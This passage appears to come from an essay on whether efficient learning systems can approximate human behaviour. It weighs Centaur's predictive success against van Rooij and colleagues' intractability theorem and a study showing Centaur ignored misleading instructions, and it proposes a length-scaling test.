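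This shows that an efficient method can learn some human behavior from samples well enough to beat chance and specialists' models. It contradicts the claim that such systems cannot approximate human behavior at all, but not the general reading of the theorem, since nobody tested Centaur on Hirahara's distributions. It is also consistent with van Rooij and Guest's footnote, because an experiment with a few buttons is a well-circumscribed task.

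Centaur's success is weak evidence about open-ended behavior. The experiments offer few options and record little of what a participant sees or thinks. The model was also built on a network already trained on a vast amount of text, so it had information about people from outside the experiments. It may also predict well by using the wrong cues. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with misleading ones, and the model still tended to choose as people had under the original instructions.

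Van Rooij and colleagues expect failures of this kind and regard them as confirmation. Anyone who finds an AI very humanlike, they write, is "not testing it critically enough". But a system can fail a test because of poor data, a poor method or too little training, even if its task is learnable. Success on situations of one length isn't decisive either, because the theorem concerns how difficulty grows with their length. A closer test would measure how a model's advantage over chance changes as the situations get longer, for example when it predicts a person's next remark after ten, a hundred or a thousand earlier ones. A steep fall would be some evidence that human behavior is hard to learn, though no finite series of measurements could establish that the advantage is negligible in the theorem's sense.
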